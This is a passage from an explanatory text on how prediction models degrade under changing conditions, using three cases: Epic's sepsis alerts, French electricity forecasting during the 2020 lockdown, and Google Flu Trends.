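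A hospital can pause a model's alerts and keep calculating its scores in the background. Kamran and colleagues had Michigan scores up to December 2020, eight months after the hospital paused its alerts. During a pause, a hospital can compare the scores with outcomes that no alert has influenced and use the results to decide whether to restart the alerts. Michigan resumed version 1 alerts at some point before it moved to version 2 in November 2024.

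Software could have caught the surge as well. The numbers of alerts and patients are known the same day, so it would not have had to wait for patient outcomes. Over the eight weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals together had between 863 and 983 alerts a day, and the share of patients with an alert was always 9% or 10%. In the second week of the pandemic, the share rose to 11% while the number of alerts still looked normal. A week later, both were outside their usual range. An average hospital in the group went from about 40 alerts a day to 57, an increase that a weekly average would easily distinguish from chance. The software would not have shown the cause, but someone would have known to look for it.

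Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to do some of this work routinely, by noticing when a model's output conflicts with their own judgement and considering whether their patients or practice have recently changed. They also want the hospital's committee to make reporting easy and to tell the person who reported a problem what came of it. The letter's checklist groups the causes of shift into technology (such as a new coding system for diagnoses), population and setting (such as a merger with rural clinics), and behaviour (such as a payment rule that rewards hospitals for recording sepsis).

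Clinicians notice false alarms much more easily than missed cases, because false alarms interrupt nurses several times a shift while a missed case triggers no alert. Michigan's nurses spotted the excess alerts within weeks, but it took a study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays to establish that the model had been missing two thirds of septic patients.

### Version 2 and tuning on local data

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Version 2 uses a different type of model, boosted decision trees with 66 inputs. The outcome also changed, to sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. Epic also changed how hospitals install the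 model, and they can retrain it on their own patients.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes this tuning at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospitals' staff matched each input to the corresponding item in their records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits from January to May 2023. They then ran it silently on 198,494 visits in 2024. A hospital with 20,000 visits a year would need more than a decade to collect as much training data. A model trained only on winter and spring visits may also be less reliable in other seasons.

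The results depended on the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition used in American hospitals' quality reports, and 0.85 under the one used in public health surveillance. The results also depended on which patients were included. About two thirds of the visits were to emergency departments and ended with the patient going home. Including these visits made ranking easier, as it had for Sepsis Watch in Ohio. Among people admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75.

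*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems that had each tuned version 2 on their own data. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
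|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all cases caught, counting the excluded ones as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%. Comparing the two versions on the same patients is fairer than comparing version 2 with the AUROC of 0.63 from 2021, which came from inpatients only and used another definition of sepsis. The comparison may still favour version 2 slightly, because its alerts were live while version 1 ran silently, and an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis.

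The new version also seems to depend less on clinicians having already acted. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss before treatment, but their Sepsis-3 AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

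The excluded cases are patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that first hour if the blood count is missing, because those scores vary too much. Some of these patients were probably so ill that staff needed no alert. But the "60% sensitivity" figure leaves out up to three in ten of a hospital's septic patients, for whom the model gave no usable warning. The last row of the table, calculated from the others, includes them.

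A hospital can't copy its neighbour's threshold, because after tuning the same score doesn't mean the same thing at both hospitals. Epic recommends a score of 25, which is not a 25% risk, as a starting point for evaluation. At that threshold, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three would catch more than 60% but with more false alerts.

Performance also still varied between sites after tuning. Michigan and Oregon, which treat the most complicated patients, had the lowest AUROCs. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, describes a study of nine hospitals in which version 1 showed a similar pattern. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from these patients' other conditions.

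It is unclear how much the tuning helps, because all four sites tuned the model and nobody ran an untuned copy alongside. Tufts Medicine, a Boston group, tested version 2 without tuning and found an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned sites.

### What happens when hospitals mute alerts

False alerts remain the main complaint about version 2. At the four sites, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting, which suppresses further alerts on a patient for some hours after the first. In their simulation, eight hours of muting greatly reduced alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

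Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that muting can also hide useful warnings. They evaluated the untuned model at Tufts in several ways on 31,951 stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis.

The AUROC of 0.86 comes from the usual method, which gives each patient one score. For septic patients, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest of the whole stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so their scores had little time to rise. The method also ignores false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay. When the team instead checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62. At an alert threshold of 25, there were 24 false alerts for each correct one,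 compared with six under the usual method.

Muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, little better than chance. Suppose a patient triggers an alert at 8 a.m. and becomes septic at 6 p.m. The alert counts as false because sepsis did not follow within eight hours, and the muting blocks any new alert until 4 p.m.

The 0.53 probably makes muting look worse than it is, because a nurse who saw the 8 a.m. alert may already be watching that patient closely. Still, it suggests that hospitals should test the model together with their muting rule. They could also let a much higher score override the muting, though neither study tried this.

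### Epic's reply, and the hospitals still on version 1

In 2026, researchers at Northwell Health combined the results of outside tests of Epic's models and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, that the current sepsis model had since done well at four health systems, and that the company already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally (TechTarget, *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

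The point about first-generation models is correct, but many hospitals still use them. In May 2025, 125 organisations used version 1 and 78 used version 2, according to Epic figures reported by Dutta and colleagues. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2. More than 100 organisations still used the original, so the old results are the relevant ones for their patients.

Some of these hospitals may have adopted version 1 late. Harris Health in Houston launched it in December 2022, after its replacement had come out. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined version 1's first full year there, covering 145,885 emergency visits. Only 14.7% of sepsis cases had an alert in the six hours before onset. When the model flagged a septic patient, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning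 time was zero minutes.

### Which failures were drift

Version 1's alerts were late from the start, because the model was trained on the moment when clinicians act. The delay was already visible in the Colorado data from 2017. The model's poor ranking of patients at Michigan also predates the pandemic. It may reflect the billing-code labels, the move to a hospital outside the training data, or both. Ageing probably contributed less, because the study period ended within three years of the Colorado hospitals getting their licence. Houston's results can't be attributed to ageing, because the hospitals there have no earlier results for comparison.

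The surge in alerts in 2020 was a real shift, at least partly in the mix of patients. It is unknown whether the model's accuracy also fell, but there is some evidence that it did not collapse. Kamran and colleagues' data run to the end of 2020, so about a third of the period falls in the pandemic, and their AUROC before onset was 0.62. The AUROC for 2018 and 2019 alone was 0.63. If the model had stopped ranking patients altogether during the pandemic, the AUROC for the whole period should have been noticeably lower. This comparison could still miss a modest decline or a loss of calibration.

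Slow drift in version 1 is likely, but it has not been measured. The closest evidence comes from *AI Gone Astray* (2022). Yang, Karstens and colleagues could not get Epic's model, so they built their own versions from its published list of inputs. They trained these on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients up to 2019. The AUROC of a recurrent neural network fell from 0.73 to 0.53. Much of that loss came in October 2015, when the hospital switched to new diagnosis codes that were not in the network's training data. The AUROC of a network trained without diagnosis codes fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

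But Epic's version 1 is a logistic regression, and the replica of that type behaved differently. The replica's AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.63, and leaving out the diagnosis codes made almost no difference, so something else had changed. One possible cause is that the hospital was taking fewer cultures early in a patient's stay, which delayed the recorded start of sepsis from nine hours after admission to 12. Yang and colleagues stress that their results do not measure Epic's product. Still, hospitals on version 1 are using weights that Epic fixed by 2018, and a similar loss over a similar period would matter for a model whose AUROC started at 0.63.

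Hospitals can refit version 2 when it drifts, but each refit needs a new threshold and another silent run. Nobody yet knows how often hospitals will need to refit it. Over 24 weeks in 2024, Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in the weekly performance of a model trained on patients from the year before. That is encouraging, but the period was short and included no disruption like that of spring 2020.

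## French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown: adapting within days

Unlike a lender, an electricity forecaster learns within a day whether a prediction was right. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, forecasters could therefore see almost at once that their models were failing and correct them daily. Researchers at the electricity company EDF used the episode to compare about a dozen ways of making these corrections.

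### Forecasting tomorrow's demand

Electricity is expensive to store, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at each moment. Producers and grid operators plan this a day ahead using a forecast of demand for every hour or half-hour. If the forecast is too high, they schedule more power stations than they need, and if it is too low, they call on reserves. Meters then record the actual demand, and the French grid operator, RTE, publishes it for every half-hour.

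Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, worked with the kind of model that EDF relies on most, a generalised additive model. It adds up a separate effect for each input:

demand = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + noise

Each f is a smooth curve fitted to past data. The temperature curve, for example, can rise in both cold and hot weather, when people heat or cool their homes. The other inputs include the day of the week, the time of year, and demand one day and one week earlier. Each of the 48 half-hours in a day has its own model. The researchers fitted these models to data from January 2012 to August 2019.

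### What the lockdown changed

France closed its schools, restaurants and non-essential shops in mid-March and ordered people to stay at home from midday on March 17. Carlini, Boulet and colleagues (2020), writing from inside the European grid operators, report in *System Operations impact of Covid-19* that electricity demand fell by 15–20%. It had fallen by about 5% in the economic crisis of 2008–2009. Demand also dropped as low in the afternoon as at night, and weekday demand began to resemble Saturday demand.

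Some of the fall was due to the weather. Enedis (2020), which runs most of France's local distribution network, reported that consumption in April was 17.6% lower than a year earlier. The month was 2.1°C warmer than normal, which was the main reason for a 12.8% fall among households and the smallest businesses. The lockdown was the main reason for falls of 29.7% among small and medium-sized firms and 20.8% among larger customers. Warm weather is a covariate shift, which a model with temperature as an input can handle. The lockdown was a concept shift, because demand on a Tuesday at a given temperature was much lower than before.

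The fixed model's average error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in its first month. Its root mean squared error rose from 1.1 to 3.0 gigawatts, about the output of two or three French nuclear reactors. The error stayed well below 15%, probably because the inputs include recent demand. When demand falls, those inputs fall a day or a week later and lower the forecast, even though the model's weights stay the same. This adjustment was not enough, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand, much as banks did with their overlays.

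### Revising the model every day

A few days of lockdown data are not enough to estimate a whole set of new curves. Obst and colleagues therefore kept the shape of each curve and adjusted only its size, which left ten numbers to estimate for each half-hour. This changes more of the model than recalibration does, but much less than a full refit.

They made the adjustment with a Kalman filter, a method that revises an estimate after each new observation and keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is. In a simplified version with only one number to estimate, the level of demand, the daily update is

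new level = old level + K × (actual demand − forecast), with K = P / (P + σ²)

Here P is the variance of the current estimate and σ² is the variance of ordinary daily noise. Suppose demand has been 60 gigawatts, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt, and years of data have made the estimate accurate to within 0.1 gigawatts. Then P is 0.01 and K is about 0.01. If demand suddenly drops to 51 gigawatts, the estimate moves down by only 0.09. But if the forecasters know that a lockdown has begun and raise the estimate's uncertainty to 3 gigawatts, P becomes 9 and K becomes 0.9, and the estimate moves to 51.9 after a single day. K falls to 0.47 on the second day and 0.32 on the third, so daily noise soon has less effect on the estimate again.

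The filter can also add a fixed amount, Q, to P every day to allow for gradual drift, as in the monthly updating that Hickey and colleagues tried for heart surgery. A filter with Q set to zero is called static and hardly moves after years of data, while one with a positive Q is called dynamic and keeps adapting. The researchers chose Q to suit the years up to August 2019, when nothing comparable to a lockdown had happened. They also tested versions with a break, in which they raised P sharply at the start of the lockdown. They set the date of the break themselves, so the filter did not have to detect it.

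Another approach, fine-tuning, starts from the old weights and adjusts them in a limited number of small steps to fit the new data better. Here, almost all the change was in the weights on recent demand. Demand normally jumps between Sunday and Monday and drops between Friday and Saturday. The jump and the drop both shrank during the lockdown, so the weight on the previous day's demand fell for Mondays and rose for Saturdays.

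The table gives average absolute errors as a percentage of demand. The last period includes almost four weeks after France began to ease the lockdown on May 11.

| Method | Sept 1 to March 15 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent demand only (ARIMA) | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Fixed additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Static Kalman filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
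| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Dynamic Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned model | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Correction from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The dynamic filter with a break had an error 43% lower than the fixed model's in the first month and 48% lower afterwards. Obst and colleagues describe the accuracy of their methods as close to that before the pandemic, which is fair for the last period but not for the first month, when even the best method had about twice its normal error.

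The experiment was also slightly easier than real forecasting. The researchers used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts so that others could reproduce the work from public data. Their models also used demand at the same time on the previous day. A forecaster who has to predict tomorrow's demand by this morning does not yet have today's figures for the afternoon and evening. Both simplifications applied to all the additive models, so they probably affect the size of the errors more than the comparison between methods.

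### Help from Italy and from Saturdays

Italy imposed its national lockdown on March 9, a week before French behaviour changed. Obst and colleagues built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on Italian data from February 28 onwards, and recorded how much each weight changed. They scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French weights. The French model could then account for the effects of a lockdown before France had any lockdown data.

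On March 16 and 17, the root mean squared error was 1,984 megawatts with the Italian correction, 2,674 with the dynamic filter and its break, and 3,005 with the fixed model. The correction cut the fixed model's error by about a third when no other method could reduce it much. But two days are a small test, and the timing favored the correction, because a real forecaster would have had to decide by March 15, before the order to stay at home took effect, that France was about to follow Italy.

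Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month, and from mid-April the model with the Italian correction had almost twice the error of the fixed one. Fine-tuning the corrected model on incoming French data reduced its error from 6.09% to 1.72%.

The researchers also combined all the forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently improved the combined result. One forecast treated every day as a Saturday. On its own it was worse than the fixed model, but including it lowered the combined error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. The other models were still predicting too much demand and this one predicted too little, so their errors partly cancelled out. After mid-April, when the others had adapted, including it raised the error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

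### Speed against stability

Any method that learns from its latest errors will also react to noise. Suppose a forecast closes a fixed share, a, of the gap between its level and actual demand every day. After a sudden 15% fall, the remaining error after n days is

15% × (1 − a)ⁿ

After a week, the forecast is still 7.2% too high if a is 0.1, but only 0.1% too high if a is 0.5. When demand is steady, though, the higher value makes the forecast react more to random daily changes. The variance of the noise in the forecast's level is a/(2 − a) times the variance of a single day's noise, or 33% of it when a is 0.5 and 5% when a is 0.1. If daily noise is 1.3% of demand, the typical forecast error in steady periods is about 1.50% when a is 0.5 and 1.33% when a is 0.1.

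Which rule is better depends on how often shocks occur. The slow rule's extra squared error after one 15% fall equals the fast rule's extra squared error over about 1,860 quiet days, so the fast rule is better if such a shock comes at least once every five years or so. A 5% shock would have to come at least once every seven months or so. These figures assume that the level shifts once and stays there, and that the noise is unrelated from one day to the next.

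A Kalman filter with a break avoids much of this trade-off because it adapts quickly for a few days and then slows down. But somebody has to supply the date of the break. If the forecasters declare a break when nothing has changed, the filter in the earlier example will carry 90% of one day's random noise into the next day's forecast.

### A competition ten months later

The French experiment was reconstructed after the fact, when the researchers already knew how the lockdown had gone. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 competition that tested forecasters under stricter conditions. The organisers released data from an unnamed city one day at a time, covering January 18 to February 16. Each day, the teams predicted demand 16 to 40 hours ahead and received the true values only after submitting.

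Twenty teams finished, but only nine clearly beat a benchmark that copied the most recent complete day of the same type. All the leading teams whose methods the organisers summarised used demand from recent days. Three of the top four combined forecasts from several models. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) describes one of these three, Florian Ziel's third-placed entry.

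Two of the researchers behind the French study, de Vilmarest and Goude, won the IEEE DataPort competition. Their 2021 paper, *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, gives each model's average error in megawatts, for a city that uses about 1,100 megawatts on average.

| Updating | Recent demand only | Linear model | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None since January 1, 2020 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
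| Static filter | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Static filter, break on March 1, 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Dynamic filter with a large Q | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

A fast filter roughly halved the error of the linear and additive models. Setting a break by hand, which had worked well in the French study, made three of the four static filters much worse. A static filter weights every day after the break equally, so by January 2021 it was probably still averaging in data from the spring lockdown. The large Q gave older data less weight, but de Vilmarest and Goude note that this setting was not the best on earlier data.

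They also tested VIKING, a method that estimates the noise and the speed of drift from the data as it runs, so nobody has to choose Q. It came within 0.3 megawatts of the large-Q filter for every type of model. VIKING is probably more useful in practice than the small difference suggests, because a forecaster can't know during a crisis which fixed speed will work best.

The winners also made their result worse by intervening. During the month they added and removed models, averaged in a simple benchmark for two days, and on February 8 relied entirely on the model that had done best the week before. Their final error was 10.84 megawatts, but it would have been 10.51 if they had kept their original automatic combination. They concluded that they had paid too much attention to short stretches of recent results. Manual corrections may still help when people have outside information. The winners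 had none about the city, whereas experts in March 2020 knew about the lockdown.

The size of the winners' lead is less certain. Farrokhabadi's leaderboard, *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, lists errors of 11.85 and 11.89 megawatts for second and third place. The organisers' report says a statistical test confirmed the winners' lead, but the third-placed entry's paper says the organisers found no significant difference among the top three. Thirty days is a short period for separating such similar results.

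### The energy crisis of 2022

The next large shock to French demand came from high energy prices and a government campaign to save energy. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, estimate that demand from October 10, 2022 to March 1, 2023 was 10.6% below what temperature and the calendar would normally imply. RTE estimated 9% for the winter. When the researchers searched the data from 2018 to 2023 for sudden changes in the average, the two largest came at the start of this period and the start of the first lockdown.

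A forecaster could not have entered the date of this break as confidently as the date of the lockdown. Demand had begun to fall in early September, five weeks before the main drop. A later analysis in *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) puts the start of the main period on October 4 instead of October 10, so the date is uncertain by several days even in hindsight.

Daily updating also worked in a test that ran to the end of February 2023. The fixed additive model had an average error of 3.5%, compared with 3.1% for a static Kalman filter and 1.9% for a dynamic one. Doumèche and colleagues then added an input based on mobile phone data, which tracks how many people are at work. This cut the dynamic filter's error by about a tenth, to 1.7%, and the fixed model's only to 3.3%. Updating the model daily therefore reduced the error much more than adding the new input did.

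Crisis data create a problem for models trained later. *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024) trains its models on data from 2018 to 2022, which include both shocks, and tests them on data from January 2023 to May 2024. A fixed model trained on such a period learns a mixture of normal and crisis behaviour that may match neither, so it may need daily updating even after conditions settle.

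### Why a change in the average does the most damage

Economists had studied sudden breaks long before the pandemic. Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that most serious forecast failures come from location shifts, which are changes in the average level of the thing being forecast. Their 2010 paper, *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, calls unanticipated shifts of this kind "the key culprit".

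A simple model shows why. Let demand depend on how far the temperature x is from its average:

demand = μ + β(x − average x) + noise

Suppose μ is 60 gigawatts and β is −2, so each one-degree drop in temperature adds 2 gigawatts. If μ falls to 51, every forecast is 9 gigawatts too high, whatever the weather. If instead β changes to −1.5, the forecast is 2 gigawatts too high on a day four degrees colder than average and 2 gigawatts too low on a day four degrees warmer. These errors matter on the day, but they average out to zero over time unless the weather stays unusually cold.

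Many economic models worsen the forecast errors that follow a location shift because they assume that a variable will return to its long-run average. Suppose a model predicts that demand will close half the gap to its old level of 60 gigawatts every day. If demand stays at 51, the model forecasts 55.5 every day, which is 4.5 gigawatts too high. Someone who copies yesterday's figure is wrong by 9 gigawatts on the first day of the shift, and after that only by the noise.

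The same reasoning explains why forecasters often add a model's latest error to its next forecast, a practice called intercept correction. This is the extreme case of the earlier rule, with *a* equal to 1. It removes the whole bias after one observation, but it also adds that day's noise to the next forecast. When conditions are stable, this doubles the error variance and raises the typical error by about 41%.

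Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, give an example in which national output at first depends only on the exchange rate and then, without the forecaster knowing, only on the interest rate. A forecast that ignores both and predicts no change from the last period can have less bias than a model that includes the correct cause.

Such a forecast can't be used to predict what would happen if a government changed its policy. Hendry and Mizon therefore propose starting from the simple forecast and adding the effect of a known policy change, estimated with a causal model. In France, a filter that had adapted to the lockdown would not have accounted on May 10 for some shops and schools being about to reopen. A forecaster could have added an estimate of the extra demand.

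The electricity results support part of this account. In the competition, the model based only on recent demand beat the linear and additive models when none of them received updates. But in the French lockdown, the forecast from recent demand alone did worse than the fixed additive model even in the first month, with an error of 5.44% against 4.83%. This is probably because French demand depends heavily on temperature. In both cases, the best models kept the weather and calendar effects and let their size change.

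### What critics reply

Some economists think that forecasters worry too much about breaks. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), Andreas Pick's summary of his work with Tom Boot, cites a 1996 study in which Stock and Watson found breaks in a wide range of American economic series, but modelling them hardly improved the forecasts. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (2020), Boot and Pick argue that forecasters should ignore small breaks, and find that breaks large enough to matter for forecasting are rarer than standard tests suggest.

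Their argument depends on the same trade-off between bias and noise. Suppose the level shifts by d and the forecaster has m observations since then, each with noise of standard deviation σ. Ignoring the break leaves a squared error of about d², while estimating the new level from the recent data alone leaves σ²/m. Ignoring the break is therefore better as long as m is below (σ/d)². If the noise is twice as large as the shift, the forecaster needs more than four observations, which is over a year of quarterly economic data. In the lockdown, demand fell by 15% and the noise was 1.3%, so a single day is more than enough. The criticism is therefore sound for many economic series but hardly applies to the lockdown.

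Another objection is that a model that has adapted to a crisis will be wrong if the crisis passes. *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2020) tested a model of the American economy and found that weights estimated on data through 2019 gave steadier and more reasonable forecasts than weights re-estimated on the newest data. The 2024 journal version reports that the model, estimated without the crisis months, did poorly in the second quarter of 2020 but afterwards matched the median professional forecaster. The model still received the latest economic figures as inputs, so its forecasts could respond to the crisis without a change in its weights, just as the fixed French model's forecasts partly followed the fall in demand.

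In the largest comparison, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) tested several methods on 60 economic series. They found that breaks mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of the series, but no single method was consistently best. Modelling the break explicitly was important in many cases, though a simpler method was good enough in many others. These results are a reasonable argument for combining several forecasts, as the most successful electricity forecasters did.

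### Why no method foresaw the first days

All these corrections depend on observed forecast errors, so none could adjust for the lockdown before it affected demand. Hendry and Mizon state that no method is robust to an unexpected break that happens after the forecast has been made. Under the competition's timetable, the forecast for Monday, March 16 would have been due on Sunday morning. The forecast for Tuesday would have been due at 8 a.m. on Monday, when the only new evidence was demand in the early hours. Wednesday's forecast would have been the first to use a full day of changed behaviour.

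Only information from outside French demand data could have helped sooner, and the Italian figures were the best available. Even with them, the error on the first two days was nearly twice the usual. Italy had no earlier European lockdown to learn from.

Once a country has been through a lockdown, its own records can help with the next. *Pandemic Aware Day Ahead Demand Forecasting* (2022) found that adding data on pandemic rules made forecasts of German demand significantly more accurate during the pandemic. But a second lockdown may differ from the first. France's restrictions in November 2020 were looser than those in the spring, and RTE (2021) found that demand, corrected for the weather, was only 2.5% lower than a year before, with part of that fall left over from the spring. A forecaster who assumed demand would again be 15% below the previous year's level would have underestimated it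 by about 13%.

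## Google Flu Trends and the assumption that the future resembles the past

EDF's researchers showed that daily corrections could repair a demand model soon after the lockdown began. Google received new official figures almost as promptly for its flu model, Google Flu Trends, but did not revise the model from September 2009 to August 2013. The model used people's Google searches to estimate how much flu was circulating in the United States. It missed the first wave of a pandemic, and after Google rebuilt it, its estimate for the peak of one winter's flu was 74% too high.

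### Fifty million searches and one equation

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu through a network of doctors, who report what share of their visits involve an influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat). The figures take one to two weeks to appear. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) set out to estimate the same share with a delay of about a day.

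They started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common American searches. For each search, they fitted a small model to the CDC figures in each of nine regions and scored it on weeks left out of the fitting. This produced 450 million models, and nobody had to decide in advance which searches were related to flu. The team then combined the best-scoring searches and kept the top 45, the number that worked best on the left-out weeks. Adding the 81st search, "oscar nominations", made the estimates much worse.

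The final model has a single input:

logit P = β₀ + β₁ logit Q

Here P is the share of doctor visits that involve a flu-like illness, and Q is the share of all searches that are among the 45. The logit is the log-odds transformation that the logistic EuroSCORE also uses. For 42 later weeks not used to build the model, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion. Google launched the service in November 2008.

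If the 50 million candidate searches had been random noise, unrelated from week to week, the best match to the 128 weeks of flu data would have had a correlation of only about 0.45 in any one region. Seasonal coincidences were a bigger danger. The training data covered four winters, and any search that peaks in winter will match flu in all four, which is how "high school basketball" got into the top 100.

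Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that strict significance tests can prevent overfitting. At a threshold of 0.0001, only about one in 10,000 irrelevant inputs passes the test. This screens out most coincidental correlations, but searches about basketball could still pass because their link with flu recurs every winter and fails only when flu arrives in another season.

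### Two failures in opposite directions

That happened in spring 2009, when a new virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States. The estimates were too low, although Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that worried but healthy people might search more in a pandemic and push them up. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that the correlation with the CDC figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave. Searches for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and for their symptoms, made up 48% of the model's search volume, and there were fewer of these searches than the number of flu cases would have suggested. People may also use different words when they catch flu in summer.

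Google launched a rebuilt model in September 2009, trained partly on the first wave of the pandemic. It used about 160 searches, only 11 of them from the old model. Searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of the volume, up from 8% in the old model. In the second wave, its estimates had a correlation of 0.985 with the CDC figures. Cook and colleagues, three of whom worked at Google, wrote that including a pandemic in the training data gave them "added confidence" in future estimates.

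In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared both models with official figures over ten flu seasons. The table shows the share of visits for flu-like illness at the peak of each epidemic.

| Epidemic | Area | Official figure | Google's estimate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | United States | 2.7% | 1.5% | Original |
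| Spring 2009 | New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% | Original |
| Autumn 2009 | United States | 7.7% | 7.1% | Rebuilt |
| Winter 2012–13 | United States | 6.1% | 10.6% | Rebuilt |
| Winter 2012–13 | New York City | 5.9% | 12.7% | Rebuilt |

The New York figure for spring 2009 exaggerates the error somewhat, because it compares emergency visits in the city with an estimate for the whole state. But the original model also did badly nationally, detecting only about 3% of the excess illness that doctors reported over the spring wave.

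Much of this does not show up in correlation. In 2012–13 the national estimates were far too high, yet their correlation with the official figures was about 0.95. Doubling every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged, just as it leaves an AUROC unchanged. For the original model in spring 2009, Olson and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.95, while Cook and colleagues had found 0.29. The two teams used slightly different weeks, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense news coverage. Both teams agree that the estimates were too low, which matters more to a health department than the correlation.

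A small change in search habits can cause a large overestimate. Suppose that in a given week, 30% of people with flu search for it, and so do 1% of people without it. If 2% of the population has flu, 1.58% of people search. News coverage then doubles the search rate among people without flu, and the total rises to 2.56%. A model that still assumes the old rates would estimate that 5.4% of people have flu, rather than 2%.

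News coverage probably explains part of the overestimate in 2012–13, but the problem had started earlier. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google had also changed its search engine. It announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if flu cases had not risen. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because Google never published the full list of search terms.

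Simple monitoring would have caught the overestimates. If a sound model is too high half the time and its weekly errors are independent, the chance of ten overestimates in ten weeks is about one in a thousand. Real errors tend to persist from one week to the next, so a sensible alarm would need a longer run, but one far shorter than 100 weeks. Cook and colleagues had written in 2011 that Google would keep updating the model every year. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) reports that the next revisions came in August 2013 and August 2014, and that the last version was not much better than the earlier ones. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 and gave no reason.

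### Repeating the latest official figure

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that uses no search data. It predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the latest figure the CDC has published, which is last week's. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, from March 2007 to August 2015.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The latest official figure | 0.20 |
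| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| The official figure from a year earlier | 0.73 |

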